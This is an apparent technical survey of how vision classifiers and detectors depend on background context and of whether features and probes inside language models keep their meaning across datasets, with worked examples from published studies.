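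Conclusions about models depend on how hard examples are defined. Across twelve kinds of object, a ResNet-50 with ordinary training had an average AUC of 0.865 on examples that were hard by co-occurrence and 0.826 on those that were hard by gist. Madras and Zemel also tested group DRO, a training method that concentrates on whichever combination of class and context has the highest loss. It raised the AUC to 0.911 on the co-occurrence examples but only to 0.849 on the gist examples. For the cows on pavement, the ordinary network gave the right answer a probability of about 0.6%, and the group DRO network gave it about 50%. For the cows behind the giraffe, the ordinary network did better, giving the right answer about 74% compared with the group DRO network's 25%.

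These photographs have the advantage of being unedited, but the object can differ along with its surroundings. One hard positive for "airplane" shows the cabin, with no sky but also no wings or tail, and a model could easily fail because those parts are missing. The averages are also not typical of COCO as a whole. Madras and Zemel chose the twelve objects, out of 171 categories, because loss increased greatly on examples of them that were hard by co-occurrence.

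### Splitting a drop in performance

Covariate shift and concept shift can both contribute to a drop in performance in a new domain. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) presents DISDE, which attributes the change in loss to three sources: an increase in examples that are hard but were common in training, a change in how inputs relate to labels, and poor performance on examples that were rare or absent in training.

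The sum can be written by going through an intermediate set of inputs, S, that contains only kinds of input found in both domains. Let P be the training domain and Q the new one. R_P(x) is the average error on inputs like x in P, and R_Q(x) is the average error on such inputs in Q. Then

E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + (E_S[R_Q] − E_S[R_P]) + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

where E_S means an average over the inputs in S. The brackets correspond, in order, to DISDE's three sources. The intermediate terms cancel, so the parts always add up to the whole drop.

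Here is an invented example with a camera that moves to a new reserve:

| Kind of frame | Share at old site | Error at old site | Share at new site | Error at new site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 5% | 40% | 5% |
| Blurred | 10% | 35% | 40% | 45% |
| Infrared | 0% | none to test | 20% | 60% |

Total error rises 24 points, from 8% to 32%. Error on blurred frames goes up because the same dark blur that used to be a zebra is now more often a wildebeest. If S is half clear and half blurred frames, 12 of the 24 points come from the larger share of blurred frames, 5 from the changed link between blur and species, and 7 from the infrared frames.

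The split depends on S, though. If S is 80% clear and 20% blurred frames, the same 24 points divide into 3, 2 and 19. Anyone who reports such a split should also report which inputs they treated as shared.

With photographs, researchers must decide which images count as alike, because no two are identical. The classifier's mistake on the cow on the beach falls in the middle term if they compare only the ground, but may fall in the last term if they compare whole scenes. The method also needs labels from both domains.

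### Pasting objects onto new backgrounds

Researchers cut objects out of photographs and paste them onto other backgrounds, so that only the background changes. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) did this in *Noise or Signal*, using ImageNet-9, a selection of ImageNet photographs sorted into nine broad classes. They made one set of images in which each object's new background comes from another picture of the same class, and another set in which it comes from a picture of a randomly chosen class. The background gap is a model's accuracy on the same-class set minus its accuracy on the random-class set.

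The comparison leaves out the original photographs because pasting can itself lower accuracy, for example by creating unnatural edges. Both sets of composites have such edges, so most of this effect cancels out when their scores are compared. If a model scores 95% on the originals, 88% with same-class backgrounds and 78% with random ones, its background gap is 10 points. The 7-point drop from the originals to the same-class composites includes any harm done by the pasting.

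*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2020) introduced Waterbirds, a dataset of images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In the training images, land birds are mostly on land and water birds mostly on water. The two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups, and worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on the group it classifies least accurately. This can be far below the average. If 95% of the test birds are on their usual background and a model gets 98% of these right but only 60% of the others, its average accuracy is 96.1%.

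The 60% is realistic, since Madras and Zemel found that an ordinary ResNet-50 got 40% of the birds wrong in its worst group on Waterbirds. Group DRO cut this error to 10.8% and raised AUC on the mismatched birds from 0.691 to 0.929. This AUC gain is about five times the gain on COCO examples that were hard by co-occurrence, and ten times the gain on those that were hard by gist. Waterbirds has a single context cue with two possible values, and group DRO receives that value for every training image. Real scenes rarely come with such complete labels, so the method would probably work less well elsewhere.

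Worst-group accuracy can also be noisy. With 50 test images in a group and a true accuracy of 60%, the standard error is about 7 points. Because worst-group accuracy is the lowest of several noisy estimates, it is too low on average.

### Accuracy against distance in ImageNet-OOC1k

In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig measure accuracy along a continuous scale of mismatch between object and background, whereas the background gap and worst-group accuracy each compare a few fixed conditions. To build their dataset, ImageNet-OOC1k, they removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, filled the holes with an image-editing model and checked each result by eye. They then pasted objects from 918 classes onto 260 of these backgrounds, producing 953,862 composites.

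The distance is between the class of the pasted object and the class of the object that originally stood in the background. The last layer of a classifier has a list of weights u_i for every class i, and classes that look alike tend to have weights that point in similar directions. For a model m, the distance between classes i and j is

D_ij^(m) = 1 − (u_i · u_j) / (‖u_i‖ ‖u_j‖)

This is 0 when the weights point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. Bersch and colleagues calculated these distances for ten classifiers. They standardised each model's distances by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, so that no model would dominate, and then took the average:

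D_ij^cons = (1/10) Σ_m D̃_ij^(m)

where D̃ is the standardised distance. After rescaling the result to run from 0 to 1, they ranked all the classes by their distance from each background's original class. On this scale the nearest neighbours of "hen" are other birds.

All 35 models became less accurate as the distance grew. Accuracy fell by 9 to 19 percentage points between the 25 nearest ranks and the 25 farthest, and by 14.5 points on average. Each step of 100 ranks multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 0.963, so a model that was right 60% of the time at the near end would be right about 51% of the time at the far end. CLIP again followed the same trend as the others.

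This decline is an average over 260 backgrounds, and for 76 of them accuracy tended to rise with distance. Accuracy mostly fell as expected in nature scenes, but rose more often in streets, rooms and other human settings. Bersch and colleagues suggest that the training photographs contain a wider range of things in human settings, but they have not tested this.

The empty backgrounds also held clues to the missing object, as water suggests an aquatic animal. All 35 models named the missing object more often than the 0.1% expected by chance, and some had the right class among their top five answers about 40% of the time. When the top answer was wrong, it was one of the 25 classes nearest to the missing object in about 25% of cases, compared with 2.9% after the researchers shuffled the object labels.

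### Is the decline an artefact?

The decline could be a side effect of pasting if, for example, objects were smaller on distant backgrounds. Bersch and colleagues measured 18 properties of the composites, including size, position and the shape of the cutout, and none had a correlation with distance rank of more than 0.027 in either direction. However, some cutouts are harder to recognise than others. When the researchers adjusted for this and for placement, size and the difficulty of each background, the average decline shrank from 14.5 to 9.9 points, so nearly a third of the raw figure seems to reflect differences between the composites other than distance. Also adjusting for the contrast at the object's edges made almost no further difference.

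The more serious worry is circularity, since the study builds the scale from classifiers and then uses it to test classifiers. The eight of the 35 models that helped to define the scale declined by 15.4 points on average, compared with 17.2 for six closely related models that did not contribute and 13.3 for 21 models from other families. Seven of the eight also declined about as much on a scale built from their own weights (11.4 points on average) as on scales built from other models' weights (11.1 points). The exception, ResNet-101, declined by 24.3 points on its own scale and 10.9 on the rest. But the other 34 models also declined steeply on ResNet-101's scale, by 20.5 points, so the result does not show a special match between ResNet-101 and the scale built from its weights.

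Bersch and colleagues then made scales from three networks that had learned from images without labels, by training a linear layer on top of each to tell the ImageNet classes apart. Accuracy fell on these scales too, by 8.1 to 12.5 points. But when the researchers used DINOv2, one of the three networks, to measure distance by how similar the photographs of two classes were, accuracy fell and then rose, ending 2.2 points above where it started. Accuracy also followed a U-shaped curve when they used distances in WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings in a hierarchy.

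A simple calculation suggests why classifier weights produce a steady decline. Suppose that each class's weight vector u has length 1, and that a background adds s times u_b to the feature vector, where b is the background's original class. This raises the score of b by s, but raises the score of the pasted object's class, i, by only s(u_i · u_b). The difference, s(1 − u_i · u_b), is s times the distance between i and b, so for a given s, the background gives its own class a larger advantage when the two classes are farther apart.

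The controls show that a model's accuracy can decline even when its weights were not used to build the scale. They don't rule out a more general connection between the model and the scale, because any classifier that separates the same classes is likely to arrange them in a similar way. The direction of the slope is therefore unsurprising, but its size is more informative because it reflects how much influence the background has.

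### Object evidence that is lost before the answer

Distance from the background could cause errors because the model never recognises the object, or because it recognises the object and then gives another answer. Bersch and colleagues investigated this in vision transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and process them together through a series of layers. ViT-B/16 has 196 patches in a 14 × 14 grid and a summary token, a separate list of activations that collects information from the patches and determines the final answer. Using a technique called the logit lens, the researchers applied the model's last layer to each patch's activations, as if that patch were the summary token, and recorded which class scored highest.

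An error counts as "found but lost" if at least 20 patches predict the object's class but the model outputs a different one. In a sample of 75,000 composites, ViT-B/16 classified 57.2% correctly, and 14.1% were found but lost, which is about a third of its errors. The right class was among the model's top five answers in 98.7% of the found-but-lost cases, typically in second place. In the remaining errors, where fewer than 20 patches predicted the object's class, the right class was in the top five only 37% of the time.

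In clear successes, the number of patches identified as the object grew over the layers from about 2 to 142. In the found-but-lost cases, it stalled at around 54. In the final layer, the patches continued to move towards the object's class, but the summary token's average closeness to that class dropped from about 48% to 23%.

A patch can yield the object's name without showing the object. The cutouts cover about 10% of the picture on average, or roughly 20 patches, so most of the 142 patches that yield the name in a clear success must show background and have received information about the object from elsewhere. The patch count is therefore a better measure of how far that information has spread than of how much of the object was visible to the model.

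Bersch and colleagues tested whether the lost answers were recoverable by swapping the top two answers when their scores were close, the runner-up's patches formed a tighter cluster, and the two classes were far apart on the distance scale. This corrected 4,705 answers and made 456 correct ones wrong, a net gain of 5.7 points. However, they had chosen the cut-offs on the same images. With the same cut-offs, four other vision transformers gained only 0.9 to 1.9 points. One of these has no summary token and averages its patches instead, but it also had found-but-lost errors, so the token cannot be the only cause of them.

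The found-but-lost cases became only modestly more common at greater distances, so they explain only a small part of the decline. Most of the extra errors came from images in which few patches yielded the object's label. At least in ViT-B/16, a badly matched background mostly keeps the model from recognising the object in the first place.

### Missed objects in ContextShift

An object detector draws a box around each object and names it, so unlike an image classifier, it can also fail by giving no answer. (Object detectors are complete programs, unlike the feature detectors inside a network.) In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) tested how five object detectors respond to changes of background. The detectors cover the main designs in current use, from Faster R-CNN, an older two-stage system, to recent transformers.

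Zlotnikov and colleagues measure how well an object o suits a scene p with normalised pointwise mutual information, or NPMI:

NPMI(o, p) = log₂[P(o, p) / (P(o)P(p))] / (−log₂ P(o, p))

P(o) is the share of photographs that contain the object, P(p) the share that show the scene, and P(o, p) the share with both. If 2% of photographs contain the object and 5% show the scene, 0.1% would have both by chance. If 0.5% actually have both, the two occur together five times as often as expected by chance. The NPMI is then log₂ 5 divided by −log₂ 0.005, or 2.32/7.64, which is about 0.30. A value of 0 means that the two occur together as often as expected by chance, 1 means that neither occurs without the other, and −1 means that they never occur together.

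Zlotnikov and colleagues estimated these shares from about 1.8 million photographs in 365 scene categories, using a separate object detector to record what each photograph contained. Pizza has an NPMI of 0.87 with pizzerias, about 0 with indoor pubs and −0.18 with zen gardens.

In the main experiment, the researchers took 1,079 photographs, each containing one labelled object, and placed every object on 30 natural backgrounds with a range of NPMI values. Missed objects rose by 90% to 227%, depending on the detector. A detector that originally missed 10 objects in 100 would miss about 33 after a 227% rise. False alarms fell by 33% to 61%. Some of this fall may be due to the test itself, because the researchers chose backgrounds without detectable objects, which left fewer things to mistake for an object.

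A detector can miss an object by drawing no box in the right place, or by drawing one but giving it too low a score to count. To separate these cases, Zlotnikov and colleagues counted any box that overlapped the object sufficiently and had a score of at least 0.01, far below the usual cut-off of 0.25. On the least compatible fifth of backgrounds, the share of objects with such a box fell by 22.5%. When the detectors still produced a box, its score was only 3.3% lower on average. Lowering the cut-off would therefore recover only some of the missed objects.

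Detectors performed best at medium compatibility, where objects and scenes occur together about as often as chance predicts. The share of objects with a usable box fell by 3.6% in the middle fifth and by 9.9% in the most compatible fifth. Zlotnikov and colleagues suspect that detectors learn quite specific patterns for how objects appear in familiar scenes. A car pasted into a street may not match those patterns in size, lighting or position, whereas a detector has learned no such patterns for cars in an unrelated scene.

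Other experiments in the study changed the scene without making it more or less compatible. The number of missed objects rose by an average of 13% on plain coloured backgrounds and 32% on blurry noise, so detectors lose some accuracy even without a misleading scene. Rotating an object within its own photograph increased misses by 94%. It is doubtful whether this is an effect of context, because an upside-down chair looks different from an upright one on any background.

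### Why does one curve fall while the other has a peak?

ImageNet-OOC1k and ContextShift both paste objects onto natural backgrounds, but performance declines steadily with mismatch in one and peaks at intermediate mismatch in the other. A difference between the tasks could help explain this. In ImageNet-OOC1k, every background comes from a photograph of one of the 1,000 possible answers, so the background's class competes with the object's. In ContextShift, scene types such as "pizzeria" are not among the answers, and the backgrounds contain nothing else for the detector to find. The background can therefore make the object easier or harder to detect, but it doesn't add a competing label.

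The scales also measure different things, with *How Far Is Too Far?* measuring how similar two classes are and ContextShift measuring how often an object and a scene occur together. A horse pasted onto a zebra's savanna would be a close match on the first scale, assuming the classifiers give horses and zebras similar weights, but a poor match by ContextShift's NPMI if few photographs show horses in such places.

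The choice of scale can change the shape of the curve. When Bersch and colleagues reordered the same composites by visual similarity of the photographs or by WordNet distance, the decline became a U-shape, although the models' answers were the same. The shape also changed when Zlotnikov and colleagues replaced NPMI. Performance rose and then levelled off when they used the raw frequency of co-occurrence, and stayed flat when they used the similarity of the words' spelling. These results do not fully explain the peak in ContextShift, because it falls in the middle of the scale, where the U-shaped curves in ImageNet-OOC1k are lowest.

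Pasting objects into scenes might account for part of the peak. Zlotnikov and colleagues repeated their test with five levels of blending, from a raw cut-out to heavy smoothing and brightness matching, and the curve kept its shape. But blending cannot correct the perspective or put a car's wheels on the road. If detectors have strict expectations about familiar scenes, as the researchers suspect, the fall at high compatibility is partly due to misplaced objects.

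Zlotnikov and colleagues also found a peak in unedited photographs, though a weaker one. They sorted 36,335 objects in COCO photographs into five equal groups by NPMI. Compared with the middle group, average precision was 23% to 35% lower in the least compatible group and 6% to 14% lower in the most compatible one. However, the groups contain different objects. Objects in their most typical scenes may be smaller or more crowded, like pizzas in a busy pizzeria, and so harder to detect for reasons that have little to do with context. Comparing objects of the same class and size across the groups would be a fairer test.

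The choice of scale is the most likely main reason for the disagreement, because it is the only one of these differences that has changed the curve with the same images and models. Ordering the ImageNet-OOC1k composites by NPMI would be a good way to check this, but neither study did so.

This makes any single figure for context dependence hard to interpret. The same answers from 35 models give an average loss of 14.5 points on the original ImageNet-OOC1k scale, a loss of 10.2 points on the scale from a DINOv2 classifier, and a gain of 2.2 points on the scale from DINOv2 image similarity. Models with similar overall robustness scores can also differ greatly in how much they depend on context. On COCO-O, a test set that includes paintings, cartoons and sketches, the detectors in ContextShift all lost about half of their average precision (49.6% to 50.8%). When Zlotnikov and colleagues changed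 only the background in photographs that could contain several objects, missed objects increased by 23.5% for the detector YOLO26M and by 71.8% for Faster R-CNN.

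## Do detectors inside a network mean the same thing on every dataset?

The patch-by-patch tests on ImageNet-OOC1k examined the inside of the network using the model's own last layer, so every result was a category name. Most units have no such names. To interpret a unit, researchers usually run a large collection of inputs through the network, pick the ten or so that activate the unit most, and look for something they share. If the top ten photographs all show dogs' faces, they call the unit a dog-face detector. This label is reliable only if the unit's top inputs in another collection would also be dogs' faces.

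### Neuron 221

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues tested this on BERT, an early language model from Google that turns each sentence into a list of 768 numbers. They treated each number as the activation of one neuron. Among 164,246 questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. Among 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia, the top sentences began with dates and reported events, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In a sample of novels, the top sentences described characters taking things out of coats, pockets and briefcases. Each collection on its own would have suggested a clear but different meaning for the same neuron.

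To find out how common this is, the researchers added a fourth collection, random sentences from Wikipedia, and annotated sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction (a random weighting of all 768 numbers), or random sentences. Two annotators judged each set. They knew which collection it came from, but not whether the sentences were top examples or random ones.

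Both annotators found a pattern for 80% of the 25 neurons but in only 14% of the 29 random sets, so most of the patterns were not just in the annotators' imagination. However, they also found a pattern for 82% of the 33 random directions. A clear pattern in the top ten is therefore no evidence that the network uses that particular neuron as a unit of meaning. On average, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. (One could insist that neuron 221 represents "song question or dated event or object from a pocket", which raises what philosophers call the disjunction problem.)

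### How one direction gives unrelated examples

Suppose each sentence were represented by two numbers instead of 768, as a point on a map, and the neuron's activation were the point's east-west coordinate. Quora questions differ from Wikipedia sentences in style and subject, so they might fill the north of the map while Wikipedia sentences fill the south. Suppose the easternmost question is at (5, 10) and the easternmost Wikipedia sentence is at (5, −10). Both activate the neuron at 5, although they are 20 units apart.

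BERT tends to place similar sentences close together. The points around (5, 10) may all be questions about songs, and those around (5, −10) may all describe battles. Each top ten would then have a pattern because its points are close together, even if neither songs nor battles become more common towards the east. In BERT itself, two sentences with the same activation on one neuron can differ in the other 767 activations.

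The evidence fits this picture fairly well. A linear classifier could tell most of the collections apart from the sentences' numbers, so the collections occupy different regions. Bolukbasi and colleagues also compared the distances among a neuron's top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. The two sets overlapped more for neurons with a pattern (0.026) than for those without one (0.010). Both figures are low on a scale from 0 to 1, so they are better evidence that neighbourhoods contribute to the patterns than for the researchers' claim that neighbourhoods are the main source.

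Pooling the collections would not remove the illusion. For a given neuron and pair of collections, the activation ranges of the top ten sentences from each collection overlapped only 38% of the time. In the other cases, every top sentence from one collection would outrank every top sentence from the other, so the pooled top ten would show only one of the patterns. Looking at each collection separately is safer.

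### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways a model might represent a concept. A global concept has a direction along which it becomes more common from any starting point. If mathematics were a global concept, moving in its direction would lead to more mathematical sentences whether one started among novels or encyclopedia entries. A dataset-level concept has a direction that works only in the region one dataset occupies. A local concept has no direction. If mathematics were local, sentences about it would form a cluster, but they would not become steadily more common as one moved toward it.

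The researchers looked for directions by counting words. They sorted each collection's sentences by a neuron's activation, divided them into five equal groups, and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from group to group. A random order would pass this test 1.7% of the time. Within a single collection, between 22.7% and 29.6% of neuron-word pairs passed, but only 1.6% passed in the same direction in all four collections.

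That is still far more than the 0.06% or so of pairs that would pass in the same direction everywhere by coincidence if the four collections were unrelated. BERT therefore seems to have some global directions and many more that hold only within a dataset. The words that most often changed steadily in all four collections were very common ones, such as "can", "is" and "are", along with quotation marks. However, a word count is only a rough measure of a concept, and it would miss a global concept that people express in different words in novels and on Quora.

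### Sparse autoencoders and the choice of features

A single neuron may simply be the wrong thing to label. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features out of many. It takes a list of activations x and computes

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)
x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

where f is the list of features, σ is a function that leaves most of them at zero, and x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of x. Training adjusts the weights W and offsets b so that x̂ stays close to x with few features active. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that first appeared in 2024, reports that neurons typically responded in several unrelated contexts and that a random sample of SAE features was easier to interpret. For 82% of the features, no neuron in the earlier layers had a correlation with the feature above 0.3.

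Features that are easier to interpret may still depend on the dataset. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for features in Google's Gemma 2 that indicate whether a question is answerable. They searched 131,000 features using 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a dataset that pairs each question with a passage that may or may not contain the answer. The best single features were about 80% accurate on other SQuAD questions, compared with about 90% for linear probes on the model's full activations.

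The researchers then tested the same features and probes on four other datasets. Both did well on equations, where the unanswerable problems contained an unknown variable. A few of the features matched the probe on IDK, whose questions resemble SQuAD's. Some features did well on questions about the ages of famous or invented actors, but the probe did badly. The features did badly on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The probes' accuracy on new datasets varied a lot with the SQuAD sample they were trained on, even though the probes pointed in very similar directions.

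For each dataset, at least one feature exceeded 80% accuracy. In the earlier of the two layers tested, though, the good features for BoolQ, equations and actors were not the ones selected using SQuAD. Combining several features raised accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single feature on the other datasets. Heindrich and colleagues conclude that the usual search can fail even when good features exist.

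It is less clear whether any of these features represents answerability in general. A feature for famous names would be enough to identify the answerable actor questions, and a feature for letters that have already appeared would be enough to identify the answerable equations. The model may use a different cue for each task, even though people apply the category "answerable" to all of them.

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) found a similar problem with deception probes in Llama-3.1-8B. The directions a probe weighted most seemed to encode surface features of its training data. A probe restricted to a small, well-chosen set of directions transferred almost as well as one trained on the new data, but choosing these directions is hard. A language model that judged them by their most and least activating examples closed 78% of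 the gap on one deception test but only 25% on another.

### A feature that did not transfer

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes for 113 yes-or-no tasks, mainly on Gemma 2 9B. Some probes used the model's full activations, and others used only selected sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. On eight tasks with shifted test data, such as translated prompts, the SAE probes often did worse than the full-activation probes.

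The SAE probes might have lost performance under the shift because they relied on spurious features, or because the relevant features stopped working. To separate these possibilities, Kantamneni and colleagues took probes with eight features, had one language model describe each feature, and had another rank the descriptions by relevance to the task. They dropped the least relevant features, which should have restored most of the lost performance if spurious features were the main problem. On two tasks, keeping only the top feature raised the AUC by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the shift had lowered it.

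One of these tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". Feature 122774, which the automatic description linked to mentions of living rooms, had an AUC of 0.99 on English text and 0.64 after translation into French. The researchers then translated the phrase itself into 15 languages. The feature responded most strongly to the English phrase and not at all to the French one.

A feature or probe that fits its label in one domain and fails in another may have too broad a label, may be real but local, or may be an artefact of the method. Different tests can distinguish these cases:

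| Explanation | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The label is too broad | Change one property that the label leaves open, such as the language | A narrower label predicts the responses in both domains |
| The feature is real but local | Train a new probe in the new domain, and alter the model's activations along the old direction | The new probe works along another direction, and the old direction still affects the model's answers in its own domain |
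| The method produced an artefact | Repeat the analysis with another seed or sample, and train a baseline that cannot see the activations | The finding disappears, or the baseline does as well |

### Labels that are too broad

The living-room feature's label is too broad. "The English words 'living room'" would be a much more accurate label, for both the English and the French text. The feature did not change between the two domains.

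Such mismatches are common even for simple concepts. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) looks for features that represent the first letter of a word, using 36 SAEs and all 26 letters. Only 5% of the 936 SAE-letter pairs had a feature that matched exactly. The SAEs learned something closer to "this letter near the start", and scores on held-out data did not reveal the difference. Labels can also be plainly wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, although its automatic description was about the names of researchers.

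We can test a feature's label by using it to predict when the feature will respond to new text. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) reports such a test on a model that retrieves medical documents. Descriptions of the features were written using one dataset, and a language model then predicted the features' activity on five others from the descriptions alone. The predictions were better on datasets where retrieval also worked better, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.94. We would expect this result if retrieval transfers where features keep their meaning, but five datasets are few for a correlation, and an unfamiliar dataset could make both tasks harder.

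Probes can have misleading labels too. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to detect harmful requests in four language models, then applied them unchanged to later models built from those four. The probes still worked, but on one set of prompts they flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless requests that sounded harmful. They must therefore partly detect alarming language, which the label "detectors of harm" leaves out.

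### Real features that work only locally

Narrowing the label does not help if a direction separates true from false statements in one dataset but tracks something unrelated in the next. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) trained probes to recognise correct answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On HaluEval, a dataset of made-up answers, these probes scored between 0.18 and 0.47, below chance. A new probe trained on HaluEval scored 0.99, and its direction was almost at right angles to the old one (cosine 0.08). The model's activations therefore separate correct from incorrect answers in HaluEval, but along a different direction. The new probe also needs its own check for artefacts, because it might have scored so high by detecting a recognisable style in the made-up answers.

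Comparing directions has a pitfall, because activations vary a lot in some dimensions and hardly at all in others. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, correct for this by weighting the comparison with Σ, the covariance matrix of the test data:

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) √(bᵀΣb))

Two probes with weights a = (1, 3) and b = (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of −0.8, so they look nearly opposite. But if the first dimension has a variance of 100 and the second 0.01, the cosine weighted by those variances is 0.998, and the probes will produce almost the same outputs. Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

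Ying and colleagues trained probes on five kinds of truth in Llama-3.3-70B: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Each probe worked well on the other four kinds. The probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lying, in which the model changes its answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. They also failed when a prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest. In that dataset, true statements count as lies because they violate the instruction, so both the inputs and the meaning of the labels have changed.

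A probe trained on all the datasets together worked on all of them, which Ying and colleagues take as proof that the model has domain-general truth directions. This result alone doesn't prove that. If one direction detects truth in logic but doesn't respond to fiction, and another does the reverse, a probe that adds the two will work on both. Leaving a dataset out of the joint training and testing the probe on it would be a stricter test.

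The evidence for local directions is stronger. The researchers first removed four directions that worked across all the datasets, then trained probes on one dataset at a time. The new probes were still accurate on their own dataset but fell towards chance on the others. Pushing the model's activations along these local directions made it more confident in correct answers relative to wrong ones, while pushing along the general direction made it slightly worse. The local directions therefore affect what the model does, so they are unlikely to be just quirks of the probes' training data.

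How well a direction generalizes can also depend on the layer it comes from. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on simple factual statements were nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards. When the statements contained "not", probes from layers 4 to 10 got almost every comparison backwards, while probes from the middle layers did well. Testing only an early layer would therefore have underestimated how general the model's truth directions are.

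Probes for some properties transfer well. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) finds that probes trained on one kind of grammatical error usually detect other kinds, although they are 14.0% or 6.6% more accurate on their own kind, depending on where in the sentence the activations come from. Probes for a learner's proficiency in a language transfer less well. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), their performance dropped by 37.9% on new collections of learners' texts, apparently because they had relied on the language and topic of the text.

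### Artefacts of the dataset or the method

A probe may succeed only because it detects wording, which can be done without looking inside the model. To test for this, *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) proposes training a second classifier on the words alone and testing both on the new dataset. The second classifier's score there is called the transfer floor. The study applied this test to Marks and Tegmark's 2023 probes for true statements. Probes trained on comparisons of numbers scored 0.97 on statements about Spanish translations, where the floor was 0.49, so wording cannot explain their success.

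The floor can also help explain a failure. When the training data contained only "larger than" statements and the test data only "smaller than" statements, the floor was 0.00. A true "larger than" statement names the larger number first, so a rule based on word order would get every "smaller than" statement wrong. The probe for a 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.07, which suggests that the probe had learned something close to this rule. The probe for a 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.55.

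The features an SAE learns also depend on its random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the seed. They paired each feature in one SAE with its closest match in another and counted the pair as shared if both the encoder and decoder weights had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 30% of features were shared in Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% in Pythia 160M, a much smaller model.

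A feature that appears with only one seed can still be meaningful. One such feature in Pythia responded to abbreviated country names in citations of Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) recount a finding by Gerasimov and colleagues that may explain this. Unstable features tend to lie in low-dimensional regions of activation space that recur from seed to seed, so different SAEs may divide the same region differently. Finding a feature again with a new seed is therefore good evidence that it is real, but failing to find it is weaker evidence that it is an artefact.

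The features an SAE learns also depend on how much data it is trained on. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on small samples of text with SAEs trained on 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words). For one design on Gemma 2 2B, 2.2% of features closely matched the large SAE's after 5 million tokens, and 28.9% did after 50 million. The small SAEs reconstructed the model's activations nearly as well as the large one, so a good reconstruction score is weak evidence that an SAE's individual features would reappear in another SAE.

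The kind of text an SAE is trained on can also change its features. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on text that the language model had generated. In Pythia 2.8B, two such SAEs shared 29% of their features, compared with 13% when the training text was a collection of instructions that the model had not been trained to follow. Training on the model's own text had no such advantage over training on ordinary web text. The researchers also ran random strings of tokens through the models and counted a feature as fake if it responded to more than 10% of them. Training on the model's own text reduced the share of fake features in five of seven models. The random-token test is a simple way to find features that respond to almost anything, but it would not catch one that responds only to the quirks of a particular dataset.

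A feature's interpretability score can vary by chance. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe SAE features, then scored the descriptions on four collections: the Pile (a large mixed text collection), web pages from C4, Wikipedia and computer code. Average scores barely changed for some measures, but individual features moved up and down the rankings. The rankings also changed when the researchers drew new examples from the same collection. On three of the four measures, a feature's scores were about as consistent between collections as between two draws from one collection, or more so. A feature that scores well on the Pile and badly on code may well be domain-specific, but to show this, a study needs to find a larger difference between collections than between repeated samples of the same one.

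## What makes a learned category hold in more domains?

### Missing features and unused features

A network that fails to recognize cows at the beach may not compute the shape of a cow at all, or it may compute the shape but give it too little weight. The encoder computes the feature vector ψ(x), and the last layer f only weights its features. If ψ(x) already contains the shape, a developer can repair the classifier by replacing f, but otherwise the encoder has to change.

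Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) turned this into a repair method in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They train a network in the ordinary way and then freeze its encoder. They collect a small set of images in which the spurious cue does not predict the class. For the cow and camel classifier, this would mean equal numbers of cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. They then fit a logistic regression to the encoder's feature vectors for these images and use it as the new last layer. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from about 75% to about 93%.

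In the cow and camel calculation, the background had log-odds of 2.94 because it predicted the animal correctly 95% of the time. In a balanced set, it does so only 50% of the time, so its log-odds are zero, while those for shape stay at 2.20. A last layer retrained on this set therefore relies on shape and is right 90% of the time on any background. But someone has to label the backgrounds first, and the method can only reweight features that the encoder already computes.

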